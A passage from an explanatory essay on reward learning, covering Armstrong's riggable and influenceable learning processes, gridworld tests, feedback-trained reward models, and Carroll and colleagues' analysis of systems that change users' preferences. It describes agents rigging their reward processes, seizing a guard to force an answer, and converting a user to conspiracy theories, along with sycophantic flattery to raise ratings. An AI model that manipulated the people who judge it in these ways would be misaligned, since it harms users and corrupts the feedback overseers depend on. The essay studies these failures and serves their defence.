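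Compensation also doesn't remove influence from a process that is already unriggable. K is zero for every action of the chess agent because inverting doesn't change the expected reward function, so the agent keeps inverting. K is also zero for the child with two independent parents. Of the two repairs, only the default-policy method removes influence that the backward test can't detect.

### The gridworld experiments

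Armstrong and colleagues tested the default-policy repair on the simulated career-seekers from the earlier account of rigging. These agents can earn 10 as a banker or 1 as a doctor, and they lose 0.1 per turn. The grid is four squares wide and three high, and an episode lasts at most ten steps.

The standard agent accepts the first answer from either parent. Armstrong and colleagues compare it with what they call a counterfactual agent, which uses the repair with "east, east, east" as its default policy. That policy takes the agent straight to the mother and then into the wall, so for this agent the correct career is whatever the mother would say. They trained both agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times in each of four settings that differ only in what the parents will say.

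The table gives the value of each agent's best policy. The true value scores the standard agent by the mother's answer.

| Parents' answers | Type of process | Standard agent, nominal value | Standard agent, true value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
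| Always the same, even odds | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first two rows are the riggable settings described earlier. In the first, the standard agent's detour to its mother loses 0.4 under both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

In the new case, where the parents are independent, the standard agent asks its father, who is closer, and follows his advice. Half the time the mother would have given the same advice, and the agent earns 9.7 or 0.7. The other half of the time it pursues the wrong career and earns −0.3. Its average reward is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent asks the mother instead, which takes two more turns and earns 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0.

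The standard agent would have done better if it had asked neither parent. Going straight for the money is worth 4.9 by the mother's standard, because she wants a banker half the time. The father's answer is independent of hers, so asking him only sends the agent to the stethoscope half the time, and on half of those occasions the mother wanted a banker. Asking him therefore halves the true value while raising the nominal value from 4.9 to 5.2.

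When the parents always agree, the counterfactual agent can also ask the father, because his answer reveals what the mother would have said.

These results illustrate the definitions well, but they are weaker evidence that the repair would work in practice. The true value comes from the mother's answer because the chosen default policy visits the mother. If that policy visited the father instead, the standard agent's 5.2 in the third setting would also be its true value. The counterfactual agent maximises the same quantity that is used to score both agents, so it can't lose by this measure. The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the repair, which is separating what the mother would have said from what the agent's own behaviour made her say. In this experiment, she gives the same answer whenever and however the agent reaches her.

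### Learning the wrong fact

A learning process can pass every test and still teach the agent the wrong thing. Armstrong warns that a constant ρ, which never learns anything, is uninfluenceable. So is a rule by which the robot finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite, since η can swap the two reward functions. A rule that always takes the infant's answer is also uninfluenceable, because what the infant would say is a fact about the environment that the robot can't change. The definition requires a fixed link from environments to reward functions, but it doesn't require the link to be a good one.

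*Learning and manipulating learning* makes the same point with the old puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask a guard at random and take the answer as correct. This is a proper learning process, even though it gives the wrong result half the time. If the guard says "cake", the AI has learned that either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death. That is a real fact, but the AI uses the wrong reward function in the case where the guard is lying.

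Under the careful option, the AI first works out which guard is truthful, then asks that guard and accepts the answer. The AI can still manipulate this process. Suppose it is almost sure that the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It isn't committed to an answer until it is certain, so it can stop investigating just short of certainty. A powerful enough AI could also take control of the guard before asking and force the answer "death". The default-policy repair is to use the answer the truthful guard would have given if the AI had asked immediately.

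## Applying the test to systems trained on human feedback

When a chatbot or a simulated robot is trained on human feedback, people judge samples of its behaviour, and a program fits a reward model to their judgements. The reward model is a neural network that estimates how much reward each piece of behaviour deserves. A second program then trains a policy to score well on that model. The designer rarely writes down a learning process ρ, so to apply the test we have to work out which part of this arrangement acts as ρ and how much history it covers.

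Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, describe the usual way to fit such a model. A teacher watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. If the reward model r̂ gives the clips totals of x and y, it predicts that the teacher will pick the first with probability

e^x / (e^x + e^y)

The teacher should therefore prefer a clip worth 0.95 to a clip worth −0.05 about 73% of the time. The program adjusts r̂ until these predictions fit the teacher's choices as closely as possible.

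The fit produces a single reward function rather than probabilities for several. So ρ is the whole fitting procedure, and it gives probability 1 to the r̂ it currently returns. Since r̂ may change between attempts at the task, the history has to cover the entire training run.

### A reward model trained once and frozen

In the experiments of *PrefMoE* (2026), each reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons and then scores every step in a fixed dataset. The policy trains on those scores. The policy's actions can't change the comparisons, so ρ gives r̂ probability 1 after every history.

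Such a process passes trivially because the belief never moves. As with any constant ρ, all four scoring rules lead to the same behaviour.

The drawback is that the agent can't learn anything more about its reward function. If the policy finds behaviour that scores well on r̂ but that people dislike, they can't correct it with later judgements. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason to keep a teacher involved during training, and report that feedback from real people prevented such exploits in their system.

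The frozen function may not match any one person's view either. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, notes that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for a given situation and action, whereas people's preferences drift. They can shift even while one person labels a long series of examples, though the fitting procedure treats the labels as independent. Freezing r̂ preserves whatever mixture of earlier and later views went into it.

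People can also give consistent answers that the model interprets incorrectly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study teachers who judge behaviour partly by where it leads. Their example has a waiting state with a reward of 0, a preparatory state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state and usually stays there for a long time. It can remain in the preparatory state indefinitely.

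Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Let r̂ be correct except that it gives 5 to the preparatory state, because teachers like to see the agent there. Staying in that state earns 5 per step under r̂, while completing the cycle earns only 105/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

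Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard fit can produce this kind of error even with unlimited data. If teachers compare single moves from the same starting point and take expected future reward into account, r̂ reproduces the value function (up to a constant) instead of the reward function. The proof requires that the comparisons link all the states. In the kitchen, the model would reward the robot for standing near the pizzas, and freezing the model would preserve that mistake.

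### A reward model retrained on new behaviour

PEBBLE trains its reward model and its policy in a loop. The agent first explores without any reward from people, looking for situations unlike those it has already seen, because teachers find clips of random early behaviour hard to compare. Then, at regular intervals, the teacher compares a new batch of clips, the program refits r̂ to all the comparisons so far, and the policy trains on the new version.

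The procedure is independent of policy because r̂ depends on the recorded comparisons and not on the agent's plans. But it fails the strict Bayesian condition as soon as r̂ changes. Under that condition, if r̂ has probability 1 now, its expected later probability must also be 1, so r̂ cannot later be replaced by a different function.

That failure alone is not serious, because a designer could replace the early certainty with suitable probabilities, as with the wrong starting beliefs in the backward test, provided that every policy leads to the same average at the end. It matters more whether the agent's behaviour can change that average.

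The robot's behaviour can change the expected probability of R_c if it sways the teacher. Suppose the owner tends to approve of whichever job they have just watched, and says "cook" with probability 0.8 after a clip of cooking but 0.2 after a clip of washing, whatever they want. If the program accepts the answer as correct, the expected probability of R_c is 0.8 if the robot cooked and 0.2 if it washed.

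The process may fail the test even if the teacher's views are fixed. The agent's behaviour determines which clips the teacher sees, and r̂ has to assign rewards to everything else. Those estimates depend on the network's design and training, and nothing ensures that they average out the same way for every policy.

An agent has a reason to rig a riggable process only if the scoring rule rewards rigging. PEBBLE's rule does not, because at each stage the policy maximises expected reward under the current r̂. This is the current-belief rule, applied by an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function (the TI-ignoring agent of Everitt and colleagues).

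Under this rule, the policy also has no incentive to seek out informative comparisons. In PEBBLE, a separate part of the program chooses which pairs of clips to show the teacher. It can choose pairs at random, pairs on which several reward models disagree, or pairs for which r̂ predicts that the teacher is about equally likely to prefer either clip.

### Re-scoring stored experience

Before PEBBLE, researchers who learned rewards from comparisons usually trained on fresh experience and then discarded it. An influential 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues did this because such training works better when the reward changes, but it also needs a lot of experience. Algorithms that reuse old moves need less, but the rewards stored with those moves come from earlier versions of r̂.

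Lee and colleagues solved this by re-scoring every stored move each time r̂ changes. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) uses the same method, with a language model instead of a person supplying the comparisons.

Re-scoring applies one reward function to everything in the store. Without it, the store would mix rewards from several functions, as the step-by-step rule does. It could then hold cooking rewards at R_c's rate and washing rewards at R_w's rate, and a lever robot trained on them could learn the nine-turn tour of both levers.

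This looks like the final-belief rule, since later learning changes the reward for earlier moves. But the stored moves are training data, and the agent does not collect their new rewards as a bonus for having changed r̂. Suppose the last lever that the robot visited sets the reward model for the rest of the training run. The robot cooks and then walks to the cooking lever. These are the rewards for its four active turns under two methods:

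| Move | Re-scored with R_c | Paid as the change in the final-belief total |
|---|---|---|
| North, cook | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| South | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| East | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| East, onto the lever | −0.05 | 0.45 |

Both columns add up to 0.80. The second column uses the method from the discussion of Q-learning. There the robot gets the extra credit for stepping onto the lever, so it learns to go there. In the first column, the robot gets the credit for cooking, and stepping onto the lever loses another 0.05. A robot that trains on the re-scored moves learns to cook and stop, which earns 0.95.

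Re-scoring therefore removes the reward for pushing the lever, but it doesn't make the lever a good source of information. If the robot pushes the washing lever by chance while exploring, the same method will teach it to wash and stop. Its reward function then depends on that chance event and is no closer to what the owner wants.

A designer can also bring the incentive back unintentionally. Suppose the designer runs the training many times, scores each policy with the final reward model from its own run, and keeps the policy with the highest total. A run that ends with R_c can reach 0.95, but a run that ends with R_w can reach only 0.45. The designer will keep a cooking robot even if the owner wanted washing, although no individual robot had an incentive to influence the outcome.

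### Feedback from users during deployment

When a system learns from its own users, the person who supplies the reward is also the person whom the system affects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), matches several training arrangements to the moment at which the person judges each step. We can match these in turn to the scoring rules for a learned reward:

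| Training arrangement | Whose judgement counts | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a user's reward model first, then optimise long conversations | The user at the start | Current belief, fixed at the start |
| Collect a rating after each reply and optimise their sum | The user at the time of each reply | Step by step |
| Collect one rating for the whole conversation | The user at the end | Final belief |
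| Collect ratings and optimise each reply separately | The user at that reply | Step by step, for one step only |

In all but the first row, ρ is the rule that turns the user's ratings into a reward function while the system is acting. This rule passes the test only if the system's replies cannot change the expected result. A rating can pass if it records a fact the reply can't change, such as whether the user's program now runs. A rating of how convincing the reply was will often fail.

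These matches hold only if the record of the conversation reveals the user's state of mind, different users change in the same ways, and the training covers the situations that arise later. Otherwise, the reward model blends judgements from different people and moments, and it is hard to say whose reward the system maximises. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not know of the second arrangement being commonly used for language models.

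The last row is not necessarily safe, even though the system considers only one reply at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining can give a short-sighted system a long horizon. Their example is a recommender that always offers the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the rest of the session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The company deploys the system, records what users watch, refits the predictions and deploys it again.

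Each refit estimates the long-run value of the current policy, and choosing the highest estimate improves that policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, the loop approaches the policy that a long-horizon learner would find, including any influence on users that increases reward later in the session. Real recommenders may never reach that policy, because they make prediction errors, their users change, and other programs filter the results. The argument also depends on a measure that includes later consequences, so it doesn't apply to ratings of single replies on their own.

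### When the system changes the person

Armstrong's theorem assumes that each candidate reward function stays the same while the agent's belief about it changes. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgements. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's action influences both the next situation and the next θ.

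In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to each step on which the system shows him a theory, but as a conspiracy theorist he assigns +100.

Suppose the system shows him theories on ten steps in a row. There are three ways to score this:

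- *Initial reward* uses Bob's function at the start, which gives 10 × (−100) = −1,000.
- *Real-time reward* uses his function at each step, which gives −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.
- *Final reward* uses his function at the end, which gives 10 × 100 = 1,000.

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob becomes the best policy once the horizon is longer than two steps. The first step loses 100, the second gains it back, and every later step adds a net gain. Under final reward, influencing him is the best policy even with a single step, because the converted Bob also approves of the step that converted him. The difference of 200 between the last two totals comes entirely from re-scoring that first step.

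This is a hard case for Armstrong's preferred rule because, by the end, Bob is no better informed about what he wanted at the start.

Initial reward protects Bob if the system meets him in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way, and converts him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob may just repeat that he wants more conspiracy theories.

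A system with a fixed reward function can also change a person without gaining from the change itself. In another of their examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he would then rate each further step at −10.

Real-time reward can even favour influence to which every version of the person objects. Carroll and colleagues construct a case with these rewards:

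| | Original state | Influenced state |
|---|---|---|
| System does nothing | 5 | 25 |
| System influences the person | 0 | 20 |

In both states, the person rates doing nothing 5 higher than acting. Over three steps, a system that never acts earns 15. If it acts on the first two steps and then stops, it earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because its first action moves the person to a state in which they give higher numbers. By the original function, this plan earns 5, while never acting earns 15. By the other function, the totals are 65 and 75. This is the same fault as a riggable agent sacrificing reward with certainty.

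Shortening the horizon removes some incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because the first step reduces its reward by 100. It might still show people clickbait, because the harm comes later, when they stop trusting the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permitted some undesirable influence or was so restrictive that the system could often do nothing.

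### Changing a preference and correcting a belief

When the owner answers "wash", the robot's belief about what the owner wants changes, but the owner's wish stays the same. If the robot could have predicted that answer, its earlier belief was wrong.

A person's tastes can change predictably without anyone having made a mistake. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong describes a person who dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. An AI that knows this expects the person's reward function to change in a particular direction. The AI would be wrong to conclude that the person already likes strawberries, and there may be no fact about which taste is correct.

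Most people would not object if the AI mildly argued for trying strawberries, but hardly anyone would accept it forcing someone to take heroin, even if in both cases the person refuses beforehand and agrees afterwards. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a numerical example, in which a fitness assistant that nudges a tired user to exercise has exactly the same rewards and transitions as Bob's case. Many people would want the assistant to act, yet no rule based only on the mathematics can distinguish the two cases.

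The two kinds of change are also hard to tell apart in practice. A person who wants food when hungry and refuses it when full could have two alternating reward functions, or one that takes hunger into account. As Armstrong notes, both descriptions fit the same behaviour. Reward models make this harder because they learn from judgements that mix preferences with moods and mistaken beliefs. If a chatbot raises its ratings by misleading users about the facts, the reward model may record a change in their preferences when there was none.

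Once a designer decides which version of the person should judge each step, every complete history has a definite score, and the problem again has a fixed reward function. The designer can then use Armstrong's conditions to check whether the system steers what it learns about that score, but not to decide whether to trust Bob before or after the conspiracy theories.

### Evidence from trained systems

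Carroll and colleagues point to two patterns in deployed systems that fit their analysis. Recommenders promote clickbait, and researchers documented in 2023 that language models often give people the answers they want to hear, a behavior known as sycophancy. In standard training, raters judge a reply after reading it, so flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts can raise the score.

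These observations show that training can favour replies that please the rater, but they are weaker evidence that a model has rigged its learning process. If raters already like flattery, a reward model trained on their ratings and then frozen will reward flattery, and the policy will learn to flatter. This process still passes the test, as did the earlier one that always rewarded smiles.

Persuasion does not prove rigging either. Armstrong gives the example of an AI rewarded for operating on patients who consent. It has a reason to talk patients into consenting, even though its reward function never changes.

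A designer could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a system under the same retraining schedule. People would judge the first copy's outputs, and their judgements would update its reward model. The second copy would receive the same sequence of reward models, whatever it did. If only the first copy learned to sway the judges, its influence on later reward models would be the likely cause. If both did, the reward models would be rewarding that behaviour.

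### Why a trained policy may not maximise its reward

The theorem compares agents that choose the policy with the highest value. Training on a reward does not necessarily produce such an agent.

Many training methods make an action more likely in similar situations if high reward followed it. The resulting policy need not contain any estimate of reward. A robot that earned its reward by cooking pizzas becomes more likely to cook when it sees them. If it never visited a lever during training, nothing has reinforced visiting levers, and it may ignore them even after it learns what they do. If it has come to pursue cooked pizzas, it might even avoid levers, because it would cook fewer pizzas if a lever set it to washing.

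The proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. The simulated career-seekers could come close to this in a world of twelve squares, but a robot in a real kitchen cannot. Some of the actions it would have to try could also destroy it.

Training that favours high-scoring policies need not eventually select those that pursue the score, because it favours anything that accompanied a high score during training just as strongly. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproductive success, and they ended up wanting food, safety and company as well as offspring.

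An agent can learn to influence its judges without having reward as a goal. If a chatbot happens to flatter a user and gets a higher rating, training makes flattery more likely, whether or not the chatbot represents ratings. Agents learn this kind of influence most easily when the reward follows immediately. Influence that requires several steps that lower reward at first, such as the lever robot's walk after cooking, is harder to discover by accident.

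Unlike the kitchen robot, language models have been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and human raters before this stage of training begins. Some of their early reasoning may therefore be about how to please a rater, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it works. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. The objection does not apply to an agent designed to predict complete histories and pick the plan with the highest V.

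The equivalence therefore shows what an objective rewards, and a designer needs separate evidence about what training produces. If ρ is unriggable, a policy trained on the final-belief objective gains nothing on average from having its past work re-scored, but it could still learn to seek re-scoring from earlier training or from a flaw in the reward model. If ρ is riggable, the designer can calculate how much extra reward the objective gives for steering, such as the 0.35 that the lever robot gains by walking to the lever after it has cooked. Whether a particular robot learns to do this depends on what it tries during training.
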